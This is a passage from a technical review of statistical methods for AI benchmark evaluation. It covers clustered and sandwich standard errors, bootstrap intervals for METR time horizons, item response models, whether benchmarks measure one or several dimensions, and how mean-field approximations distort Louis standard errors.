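One remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new data by randomly flipping the signs of residuals, with all the residuals in a cluster flipped together. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applies it to a regression with 22 clusters of tasks. The p-value rises ninefold, from 0.0002 to 0.0018, but is still small enough to support the finding.

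Clustering standard errors can help a lot when there are many groups. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026), a study of how travellers choose routes, simulates data sets of 10,000 trips. When 500 travellers made 20 trips each, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only about a third of the time, while intervals clustered by traveller contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

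Sandwich standard errors can perform worse than model-based ones when the model is right. *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables* (2026) compares the two in regressions on 30 individuals. When the regression errors were uncorrelated, the model-based version gave the more accurate false-positive rate. As the correlation increased, the average model-based standard error stayed at about 0.36, while the false-positive rate with that method rose from about 5% to 27%. The sandwich was the better choice in the correlated cases. An analyst with few groups therefore has to choose between a noisy sandwich standard error and a precise model-based one that may be far too small.

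### Clustered errors on plain accuracy

An evaluator who reports plain accuracy can use a much simpler sandwich. The estimate is the average score s̄ over n questions, each question contributes s − s̄, and H is n. If the questions fall into clusters c, such as several questions about one passage, the formula becomes

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (s_i − s̄))².

Evan Miller of Anthropic brought this formula to AI evaluation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared clustered and ordinary errors on real results from Anthropic's models:

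| Test | Related questions | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Same maths problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The difference between DROP and RACE-H shows that shared passages alone do not determine the size of the correction. Miller also applies the formula to the difference between two systems' scores on each question. This usually gives a smaller standard error than treating the two scores as independent, because systems tend to miss the same questions.

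Clustering can even lower the standard error of a comparison. In a simulated regression with 40 clusters of ten observations, *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) finds that clustering multiplies the variance by 7.94 for an effect that varies only between clusters, but by 0.23 for one that varies only within them. A hard repository in a benchmark may lower every system's score without changing the gaps between systems much. Evaluators should therefore compute a clustered standard error for the gap itself, since inflating both systems' error bars could hide a real difference.

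An alternative to clustering standard errors is to give each cluster a random effect in the statistical model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's work to many systems and shows that the two approaches give the same variance on average if every pair of questions within a cluster has the same covariance. If the questions about some passages are much more repetitive than those about others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the random-effects model replaces the differing covariances with a single pooled value. The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes clustering easier by computing clustered errors for evaluation results.

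Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but useful when the estimate or the sampling is complicated. The time horizon is a more complicated estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the system has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve, with human time as the item difficulty.

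Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks. The bootstrap for the time horizon draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fit also weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the weight of a family of one, instead of 16 times.

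METR resamples separately for each system. The resulting intervals work for judging one system at a time, but they do not show how much of the error two systems share. Using the same resampled families and tasks for every system would also give the error of the gap between two systems.

### New answers or new questions

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary over repetitions, and the methods differ in what changes between repetitions. Lewis and Poole's bootstrap simulates new votes on the same roll calls. Takayama and Shimizu's ability errors measure variation when the same systems face new items, while their item errors measure variation when new respondents face the same items. The clustered version of Louis' method measures variation across new groups of items, such as problems from other repositories. METR's bootstrap covers new families, tasks and attempts.

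For plain accuracy, Miller divides the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. In Miller's example, a system's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The first part is then 1/12 per question and the second is 1/6. With 400 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Attempts per question | Same questions again | New questions |
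|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 |

More attempts can remove all the uncertainty about a system's accuracy on these 400 questions, but at least 1.4 points of uncertainty about its accuracy on similar questions will remain.

The distinction works differently for a 2PL capability score. A harder set of questions lowers accuracy but should not lower the ability estimate much, because the model accounts for each item's difficulty. The remaining error comes from uncertainty about the item parameters and from chance variation in how well questions of equal difficulty suit a particular system.

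This second kind of variation explains why a Louis standard error can be large for a system that never changes its answers. A system that gives the same 400 answers every time would get the same score on a rerun, yet Louis' method could still give a standard error of 0.056. That standard error describes how much the score would vary across new sets of questions with similar difficulty and discrimination. An evaluator who wants to know how much a rerun might change the score should run the system again and measure the difference.

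A standard error that accounts for new questions also requires some idea of where those questions would come from. METR designed its own tasks rather than drawing them from a list of all software work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats METR's 228 tasks as a sample from a wider distribution, but that distribution is an assumption, and resampling the tasks can't show whether they represent it well.

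The choice of resampling unit can change a comparison considerably. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) scored five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model by the average of their accuracies on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 maths problems. When they resampled single questions, the much smaller GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance, and the errors of two versions typically had a correlation of 0.46. The correlation was 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects.

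If two scores have equal standard errors and their errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of one score. The multiplier is 1.04 for a correlation of 0.46 and 0.40 for 0.92, although each score's own error is probably larger when whole subjects change. The right calculation depends on whether the evaluator has in mind another test on the same 57 subjects or one that could cover different subjects.

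## The case against a single capability scale estimated from few systems

A sandwich standard error allows for a wrong item response curve, but it still describes the uncertainty in a single score per system. Some critics doubt the score itself, arguing that a few dozen systems are too few to estimate the item parameters behind it and that systems with different strengths may not fit on one scale.

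### Too few systems for the estimators

Benchmarks usually have far fewer respondents and far more items than the human tests that psychometricians developed the standard estimators for. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating response matrices under three item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. They compared four estimators across 18,000 conditions.

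The four methods were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese network. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the respondents' abilities and usually assumes that those abilities are normally distributed. Markov chain Monte Carlo is the kind of sampler that Clinton and colleagues used. The pseudo-Siamese network trains one neural network to estimate abilities and another to estimate item parameters.

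Jiang and colleagues found that the classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few systems or the abilities are far from normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) cites their finding that 30 respondents are too few to recover item parameters well.

Thirty systems are too few to estimate an item's slope precisely. Suppose the systems' abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an item has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Even if the analyst knew every ability exactly, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.48, so its 95% interval would run from almost 0 to almost 2. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error would be 0.08.

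With very few systems, the slope may have no finite estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that if every observed system above some ability succeeds on an item and every system below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better. This can easily happen by chance. Five systems with abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 will produce this pattern about 57% of the time on an item with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

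Jiang and colleagues' four estimators did not include Seo and colleagues' variational method with Louis standard errors. That method assumes a normal distribution for the item parameters, which keeps the slopes finite, and it assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed. But when each item has only a few answers, the assumed item distribution has more influence and is harder to check against the data. Jiang and colleagues judged the estimators on rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics, and good results on those would not guarantee good standard errors.

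Real sets of systems are often lopsided or clustered. The fitted abilities in *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, have a skewness of −0.98, with a long tail of weak systems. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the pseudo-Siamese estimator using 12 systems, eight of them strong and four chosen for being relatively weak. From these they estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items.

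### Stable rankings from unstable items

Rankings can be stable even when item estimates are poor, because errors on hundreds of items partly cancel. When Zhou and colleagues split their test data in two and ranked the 12 systems on each part, the two rankings disagreed on at most three of the 66 pairs of systems, whichever estimator they used. The item estimates were less stable. When they refitted their network to random subsets of the items, the discriminations correlated at only 0.74 to 0.82 with those from the full data. The ranking test was fairly easy, though, because the four weak systems were probably far below the rest.

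*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulties estimated from 12 systems also stay stable when any one system is left out. But each refit still uses 11 of the same 12 systems. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing two separate halves. In that test, the AdvBench items that had seemed most discriminating lost most of their discrimination unless the analysts used priors.

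Bulut compared the one- and two-parameter models on 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted better, but the two sets of abilities had a correlation of 0.995, and Bulut reasonably concludes that using the simpler model changes the ranking little. However, the abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so even with that correlation, a run's two scores typically differ by about 0.18 once they are on the same scale. The median standard error is 0.14. Choosing one model over the other can therefore move a score by more than its standard error, and neither model's standard error accounts for that choice.

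Jiang and colleagues advise analysts to simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether the estimator recovers the known values. Bulut did this for leaderboards with 15 language models and six scaffolds. Each simulated leaderboard contained only 30% or 60% of the 90 possible model-scaffold combinations, but the estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, and the estimated task difficulties at 0.96.

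The intervals were less accurate. For combinations missing from the leaderboard, 95% intervals for the predicted ability contained the true value only 82% to 92% of the time. Bulut attributes this to having just six scaffolds, which made the estimated uncertainty about each scaffold's effect too small. This kind of check also can't reveal skills missing from the fitted model, because they are missing from the simulated data too.

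None of this is an argument against collecting item-level results. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the simulation study, argues that a science of AI evaluation requires them.

### How many dimensions benchmarks have

Using a single scale means assuming that one ability explains why systems that do well on some items also do well on others. Researchers test this assumption with factor analysis, looking for a few underlying scores, called factors, that reproduce the correlations between tests. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation.

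There is strong evidence for one dominant dimension on capability benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation between 156 systems on ten benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explained 95% of the variation on 23 cybersecurity tasks, though with only ten systems.

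Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker result, with the first component capturing about half of the variation in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A second, borderline significant component was high for systems relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and maths. Anthropic's Claude systems had the highest values on this component, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had one of the lowest.

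Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. The "contingent" one is that the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, but in the contingent case a developer could improve one skill without the others, and the single score would then describe its systems less well.

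Including systems from many years also raises the correlation between benchmarks because, as Epoch AI notes, systems released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose that coding and maths skills are unrelated within each generation of systems, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If the generation averages for both skills rise together, with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation over all systems is 0.8. One component then captures 90% of the variation, although it captures only 50% within a generation. A buyer choosing between this year's systems would learn little about their maths skills from their coding scores.

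More dimensions appear when the tests are more varied. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, fitted a multidimensional item response model to the answers of 100 open-weight systems on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks measure general reasoning and ten come from a safety suite. The model was fitted without these labels, but its two main dimensions were reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

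Some benchmarks measured something other than what their labels suggest. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators often count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and almost none with the safety dimension. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, requires a system to keep track of who is who. XSTest, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, was related to both dimensions.

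BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a system does equally well on every question in a benchmark. A one-dimensional model would also improve on that method by allowing some questions to be harder than others, so the gain is not good evidence for the second dimension. The plain average ranked systems on held-out questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did. Ai2 cautions that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all 100 systems date from March 2025 or earlier.

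*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of benchmark structure. It used more than 4,000 systems from the Open LLM Leaderboard to compare six possible structures for the leaderboard's six benchmarks. These included a single general factor, a separate factor for each benchmark, and a bifactor structure, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The full set of questions was too large to fit, so the study repeated the analysis on many random subsets of questions.

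Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure. It gave a right answer a higher predicted probability of success than a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the single factor. The general factor was strong and stable across subsets of questions. However, they warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has established whether they do so for AI systems. They also found leftover correlations between questions under every structure, which is a problem for the assumption of local independence.

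Systems tuned to follow instructions with a chat template scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. These opposite differences would partly cancel out in a single score.

Hardy and colleagues' ranking of the systems by the general factor was broadly similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the about 40 systems in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The new ranking also accounts for each system's size, type of tuning and contributor, so the extra dimensions may explain only part of the change.

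| Data | Systems | Share of variation on the first dimension | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 cybersecurity tasks | 10 | 95% | 1 |
| 10 capability benchmarks | 156 | 75% | 1 |
| Epoch AI's capability benchmarks | Those with at least 8 scores | About 50% | 1, and a borderline second |
| 8 safety benchmarks | 134 | 47% | 3 |
| 16 reasoning and safety benchmarks | 100 | Not reported | 2 |
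| 6 Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks | Over 4,000 | Not reported | 1 general and 6 specific |

The percentages come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a single scale seems to summarize a broad range of systems reasonably well on capability tests, but poorly when the tests include safety.

### What a one-dimensional standard error measures

Suppose a test has 300 coding questions and 100 maths questions, all with α = −1 and β = 2. System A has a coding ability of 1 and a maths ability of 0, and system B has the reverse. Each system has a 73.1% chance of answering a question correctly in its stronger subject and a 26.9% chance in the other. On average, A gets about 246 questions right and B gets about 154.

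A one-dimensional model with these item parameters gives A a capability score of 0.74 and B a score of 0.26, each with a standard error of 0.051. The gap is 0.47 with a standard error of 0.073, so A appears clearly more capable. If the test had 100 coding questions and 300 maths questions, A and B would swap scores, with the same standard errors.

Both results are correct descriptions of a blend of the two skills. More generally, if item j depends on skill k(j), a one-dimensional score is approximately

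θ_i ≈ Σ_j w_j θ_i,k(j) / Σ_j w_j, where w_j = β_j² p_j(1 − p_j).

The weight w_j is the item's information at the fitted score. This follows from the equation for the ability estimate, Σ_j β_j(y_ij − p_j) = 0. On average, y_ij differs from the fitted p_j by about β_j p_j(1 − p_j) times the difference between the skill the item needs and the fitted score, so the estimate is the score at which these skill differences, weighted by information, sum to zero. For system A the formula gives 0.75, close to the exact 0.74.

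The standard error describes how precisely the test measures this blend. In the example, 0.051 is correct if each question on a new test is drawn at random, with a three-in-four chance of being a coding question. If every new test had exactly 300 coding questions, the score's standard deviation would be slightly lower, at 0.047. Neither figure includes uncertainty about whether three to one is the right mix. Adding questions in the same proportions would shrink the standard error towards zero without improving the choice of proportions.

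The weights also depend on the slopes and difficulties. If a test has equal numbers of coding and maths questions near a system's level, but the coding slopes are 2 and the maths slopes are 1, coding counts four times as much. If both slopes are 2 but the difficulty is 0.5 for coding questions and 3 for maths questions, the score of a system near 0.5 is about 97% coding, and the score of a system near 3 is about 97% maths. The leaderboard would show both systems on one scale, although their scores would reflect almost entirely different skills.

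When the analyst estimates the slopes, the choice of systems affects the weights too. An item gets a steep slope if success on it tracks the main difference among the systems in the table. If they differ mostly in coding, coding questions get steep slopes and maths questions get flat ones. With different systems, the same questions could produce a score that blends coding and maths differently.

A plain average is also a blend, with equal weight for every question, and it can disagree with the item response score. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two systems with the same accuracy can have different abilities in an item response model if they miss questions with different discriminations. But readers can at least see the average's weights without fitting a model.

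### Separate scores with stated weights

Multidimensional models offer a way out. With two skills, the log-odds of success become

α_j + β_j1 θ_i1 + β_j2 θ_i2,

and each system gets two scores with a 2 × 2 covariance matrix Σ. An evaluator who wants one number can choose weights w and calculate its standard error as √(wᵀΣw).

In the example, A's coding score would be 1 with a standard error of 0.065, and its maths score would be 0 with a standard error of 0.113. With equal weights, its overall score would be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.065. System B would have the same overall score and standard error, so the two would tie. The one-dimensional model put A ahead by more than six standard errors because of the number of coding questions.

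Choosing weights is partly a value judgement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make this point about safety. An unweighted average gives extra weight to behaviour that several benchmarks measure, and a system can raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind. They recommend reporting separate scores and justifying any weights. The same advice applies to capability, at least when systems have clearly different strengths.

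Seo and colleagues' method could be extended to two dimensions. Each item would have one intercept and two slopes, and the item updates would keep their form because the exponent in the Pólya–Gamma identity would still be quadratic. Louis' method would give a covariance matrix for all the scores. For the 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have 274 unknowns, with two abilities for each system and six numbers for the spread of the item parameters.

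The small number of systems is again a problem for a two-dimensional model. The analyst can shift either score, and stretch or rotate the pair, without changing any probability, so fixing the scale takes six constraints instead of two. Each item also has another slope to estimate from the same number of answers. WebArena's 14 systems could hardly support such a model. An evaluator with so few systems may do better to sort the questions into coding and maths in advance and fit a separate one-dimensional model to each group, though the sorting is a judgement.

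### Missing results

Defenders of item response models can also point out that the alternative, a plain average, mixes ability with difficulty when systems have taken different tests. With slopes of 1, a system of ability 2 facing questions of difficulty 1 succeeds 73% of the time, and so does a system of ability −0.5 facing questions of difficulty −1.5.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this problem in four settings and compared each estimated ranking with the true one. In the worst case, eight security products faced six kinds of attack, with a third of the results missing. One weak product faced only the three easiest kinds, and the best product faced mostly hard ones. Ranking by plain averages gave a rank correlation of 0.809 with the true ranking, while the 2PL model recovered the order perfectly. The 2PL model's lowest average correlation across the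 four settings was 0.996.

Kang then varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulties across 150 combinations, with ten systems and ten items. When weak systems tended to lack results on the hard items, the correlation fell as low as 0.24 for plain averages but stayed at 0.993 or above for the 2PL model. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for plain averages was 0.77.

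Missing results in real benchmark data are often not random. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that LiveCodeBench's table is 88.8% full because older systems have results on only 713 or 880 of its 1,055 problems. If the newer problems are harder, plain averages overstate the older systems' capability. Because so few results are missing, the effect on the ranking is probably much smaller than in Kang's extreme cases.

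Kang's simulations also tested the 2PL model under favourable conditions. The data came from a one-dimensional 2PL model, and each system attempted each item between 100 and 1,000 times, so the item parameters were much easier to estimate than on a benchmark with one attempt per question.

When a benchmark tests several skills, missing results can distort the 2PL model's scores as well. Suppose system A is better at coding and system B is better at maths. Both would score about 1 if evaluators ran each system only on questions in its stronger skill, and about 0 if they ran each only on questions in its weaker one. The model corrects for the difficulty of the questions a system has faced, but not for which skill they test.

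## Whether Louis' method reproduces the model's own sampling variation

Even if one scale describes the systems perfectly, a Louis standard error is useful only if it matches how much the scores would vary over repeated data. Seo and colleagues tested this with simulated and real votes from chambers of about 400 members, and the method worked well. But on benchmarks with 20 or 30 systems, the mean-field approximation can badly distort the standard errors.

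### Tests at the size of Congress

In their first simulation, Seo and colleagues simulated votes by 400 legislators on 1,000 bills. They drew half the ideal points from a normal distribution centred on −2 and half from one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The intercepts and slopes were independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for all 400 legislators. Each coverage rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points from chance alone, so the rates were about as close to 95% as one could expect. The largest bias in an ideal point was about 0.04.

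In a second, more realistic simulation, Seo and colleagues fitted their model to the 112th House, with 395 members and 1,455 votes, and treated the estimates as the truth. They simulated new votes and left blank every cell that was blank in the real data. They also analysed the real votes of the 113th and 118th Houses. In each case they compared the Louis standard errors with those from a parametric bootstrap of 100 refits, and the two agreed closely. Both were larger for legislators far from the centre and for those who had missed many votes.

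This agreement is weaker evidence than the coverage results. Seo and colleagues show it in scatter plots with logarithmic axes, on which a 10% difference is hard to see, and 100 refits leave some random error in each bootstrap figure. They report coverage only for the first simulation, where the item parameters came from the kind of distribution the method assumes. For the real votes, nobody knows the true ideal points, so the agreement shows only that two calculations based on the same fitted model give similar answers.

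In another simulation, each group of four consecutive bills shared an intercept and slope, and the Louis and bootstrap errors still matched. Seo and colleagues offer this as a check on the mean-field approximation, but caution that it covers only one setting. The check is not very demanding, because the approximation's main simplification is to separate the Pólya–Gamma weights from the item parameters, and sharing parameters between bills does little to test that. The simulation also does not test what happens when local independence fails, because the votes on the four bills were still independent once the parameters were fixed.

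### Why the older bound gives the wrong errors

Seo and colleagues ran the same tests on an older variational method, which uses a bound that Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan published in 1997. For any number ξ, the bound is

log σ(x) ≥ log σ(ξ) + (x − ξ)/2 − ½w̄(ξ)(x² − ξ²),

where σ is the logistic function and w̄(ξ) is the mean of a Pólya–Gamma weight, PG(1, ξ). The right-hand side is quadratic in x, which makes the updates easy. At x = ξ it has the same height and slope as the true curve, so it leads to good estimates.

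Both methods use w̄ in the same way, so they make the same updates. *Conditionally conjugate mean-field variational Bayes for logistic models* (2017) proved this equivalence for logistic regression. In Seo and colleagues' first simulation, the biases of the two methods differed by at most about one millionth.

The standard errors differ because Louis' method computes them from curvature. With the item parameters known, the true log-likelihood has curvature p(1 − p) in x, ignoring the sign, while the bound has curvature w̄. The two are equal when x is zero, but the bound is too sharply curved everywhere else. The Pólya–Gamma version corrects for this by subtracting the variance of the weight, which reduces w̄ to p(1 − p). The older version treats ξ as a constant, so it has no variance to subtract.

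The effect depends on how far the success probabilities are from one half. This table shows what would happen if every item had the same value of x = α + βθ, up to its sign:

| Size of x | True curvature | Bound's curvature | Standard error, as a share of the correct one | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 | 92% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.190 | 74% | 85% |
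| 3 | 0.045 | 0.151 | 55% | 72% |

Seo and colleagues found the same pattern. With the older bound, coverage was well below 95% for most legislators, and the Louis standard errors were far from the bootstrap standard errors in both simulations and on the real votes.

They also cite *A Note on Standard Errors for Multidimensional Two-Parameter Logistic Models* (Xiao, Wang and Xu, 2024) as evidence that the bound is unsuitable for standard errors. That study supports the warning but not the explanation. It used a form of supplemented EM to compute standard errors for item parameters, with the abilities as the unseen quantities, and they were too large rather than too small. An analyst therefore can't correct standard errors based on this bound just by making them larger. A bootstrap with prior distributions on the items was less biased under most conditions.

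### The scale and the omitted block

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Seo and colleagues invert A alone instead of A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ. Doing so treats S, the covariance matrix of the item parameters, as known. A later revision gives the full formula and no longer mentions leaving anything out. But the full formula cannot work if computed exactly, because nothing in it fixes the scale.

Suppose an analyst shifts and stretches every ability, replacing θ_i with a + bθ_i. The success probabilities stay the same if each item's parameters change to

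α_j′ = α_j − (a/b)β_j

β_j′ = β_j/b.

The new pair is a linear function of the old one. Since the old pair has a normal distribution with mean zero, so does the new pair, and only its covariance matrix is different. If M is the matrix with rows (1, −a/b) and (0, 1/b), the new covariance matrix is M S Mᵀ. The likelihood, averaged over the items, therefore satisfies

L(θ, S) = L(a + bθ, M S Mᵀ)

for every a and every b except zero. S can absorb any change of location or unit, so the data can't determine either of them.

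The likelihood therefore has a flat ridge instead of a single peak. The gradient is zero everywhere on the ridge, so it doesn't change as the analyst moves along it. If u is the change in the abilities and v is the change in S, this means that

A u + B v = 0

Bᵀ u + C v = 0.

Solving the second equation for v and substituting it into the first gives

(A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ) u = 0.

This holds when u is a column of ones, which shifts every ability equally, and when u is the column of abilities, which stretches the scale. A matrix that turns a nonzero column into zero has no inverse, so the exact full formula gives no standard errors. A computer may still produce standard errors, because sampling error and the mean-field approximation keep the matrix from being exactly singular, but their values would depend on the sampling and approximation errors.

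In the two directions u that change the scale, B C⁻¹ Bᵀ u equals A u, so the omitted term B C⁻¹ Bᵀ is as large as A there. Its individual entries can still be tiny when there are 400 legislators, because the effect is spread over the whole matrix.

Leaving the term out is therefore the right choice, or nearly so, because holding S fixed sets the scale. But S contains three numbers, and only two are needed to set the scale. The part of the intercepts' variance that the slopes do not explain is s₁₁ − s₁₂²/s₂₂, where s₁₁ and s₂₂ are the variances of the intercepts and slopes and s₁₂ is their covariance. Shifting or stretching the scale does not change this quantity, so it is a real unknown that the method treats as known. Hundreds of items would give a good estimate of it, so the effect should be small.

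With S fixed, each standard error should also include the error in locating the whole group relative to the items. In the first simulation, the standard error is roughly 1/√1,000, or 0.032, for a shared shift and 1/√2,000, or 2.2%, for a shared stretch. A legislator at 0 has a standard error of about 0.052 relative to the others and 0.061 with the shared errors included. For a legislator at 2, the figures are 0.109 and 0.122.

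Standardising the estimates, as Seo and colleagues do, removes the shared errors. Intervals that included those errors would then be too wide, with coverage of about 97% or 98%. The reported coverage of about 95% suggests that the standard errors leave out the shared errors. The mean-field approximation can explain this omission and why the method may fail with fewer respondents.

### Mean-field errors with few systems

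Mean-field distributions are usually too narrow because they ignore dependence among the unseen quantities. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) shows that their precision includes information that the unseen data would have supplied but the observed data do not. In a simulation with 500 observations from three overlapping groups, the mean-field interval for a group's centre was 0.303 long however much the groups overlapped, and it contained the true centre too rarely when they overlapped heavily.

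Louis' method subtracts missing information, but Seo and colleagues use a mean-field distribution to calculate how much to subtract. This causes two errors with opposite effects. The first makes the item parameters look too certain. Each answer should add p(1 − p) to the precision of an item's intercept, but the approximation adds w̄. When x is 2, it adds 0.190 instead of 0.105.

The second error exaggerates how strongly the gradient responds to the intercept. The gradient contains the product of the weight and x. The weight tends to fall as x moves away from zero, so the product grows at a rate of only p(1 − p). The mean-field approximation holds the weight's distribution fixed as x varies, so the product grows at the faster rate w̄. Variance depends on the square of this rate, so the second error can outweigh the first, in which case the method subtracts too much information.

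The excess builds up in the direction that all systems share. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items with a known slope of 2, and that the unseen intercepts have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Half the systems have ability −1 and half have ability 1, so x is about 2 or −2 everywhere and the success probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88. Applying the published formula to this example, with S held fixed, gives these standard errors for one system:

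| Systems | Exact Louis formula | Mean-field version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.156 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.156 | 0.181 |
| 25 | 0.156 | 0.297 |
| 30 | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
| 400 | 0.156 | 0.154 |

With 25 systems, the mean-field standard error is nearly double the exact one. With 26 to 28, the formula gives a negative variance and therefore no standard error, and with 30 the standard error is a third too small. This happens because the information about a shared shift falls towards zero as systems are added and then becomes negative. Inverting a number close to zero produces a very large error, positive or negative, which enters every system's variance.

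With 400 systems, the problem doesn't show in the individual standard errors, because the shared direction is only one of 400. The mean-field version leaves out the shared error and gives almost exactly the spread of the systems' positions relative to their average, which is also 0.154 here. This would explain the good coverage in Seo and colleagues' simulation. But the full covariance matrix would still be wrong, with a negative variance for the systems' average score. Even on a large leaderboard, this could cause problems for an analyst who uses the matrix to simulate scores and study rankings, or to convert the scores to another scale.

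The point of failure depends on the table. In the example, it would move from 26 systems to about 99 if x were 1 instead of 2, because w̄ and p(1 − p) are closer there. A wider spread of intercepts would lower it. The real model also has unknown slopes, which add a second shared direction. The example therefore shows only that agreement at 400 respondents is poor evidence of agreement at 25, and an evaluator can't use it to determine which leaderboards are safe.

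Changing the Louis step would avoid the breakdown. The weights help fit the model, but Louis' formula doesn't need them. An analyst can instead use the gradient and information of the logistic curve itself, β_j(y_ij − p_ij) and β_j² p_ij(1 − p_ij), and average them over the approximate distribution of the item parameters. This adds little work because Seo and colleagues already draw samples from that distribution. In the example, this version gives 0.155 or 0.156 for every number of systems in the table. That is still slightly too small because the approximate distribution understates the uncertainty in the item parameters.

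Mean-field approximations can err in both directions in other models too. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in Bayesian linear regression, these approximations understate the variance of the parameters but can overstate the variance of predictions where the training data are concentrated.

Seo and colleagues say they know of no theoretical guarantee for variational estimates in item response models. Yan, Xu and Wang (2025), in *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension*, study mean-field methods for a broad class of models with unseen variables, in which the number of parameters can grow with the data. One of their error bounds is small only when the number of observations is much larger than the cube of the number of parameters. If items count as observations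 and abilities as parameters, that cube is 2,744 for WebArena, which has 812 items, and 2.4 million for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. The method may still work when such a bound is large, but the theory doesn't show that it will.

### The gap from Bayesian standard deviations

Seo and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian probit model using a standard program's default priors, which had a variance of 1 for the ideal points and 25 for the bill parameters. The Louis standard errors were usually smaller than the posterior standard deviations, especially for legislators near the centre.

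They attribute the gap to the priors, saying that the Louis errors reflect only sampling variation while the posterior also includes uncertainty from the priors. This is not a very convincing explanation for larger posterior spreads, because a prior adds information and usually makes a posterior narrower. *Bayesian Prior Choice in IRT Estimation Using MCMC and Variational Bayes* reports simulations of item response models in which the Bayesian methods mostly gave smaller standard errors than maximum likelihood for the probability of a correct answer. The only exception was a sampler with a very vague prior.

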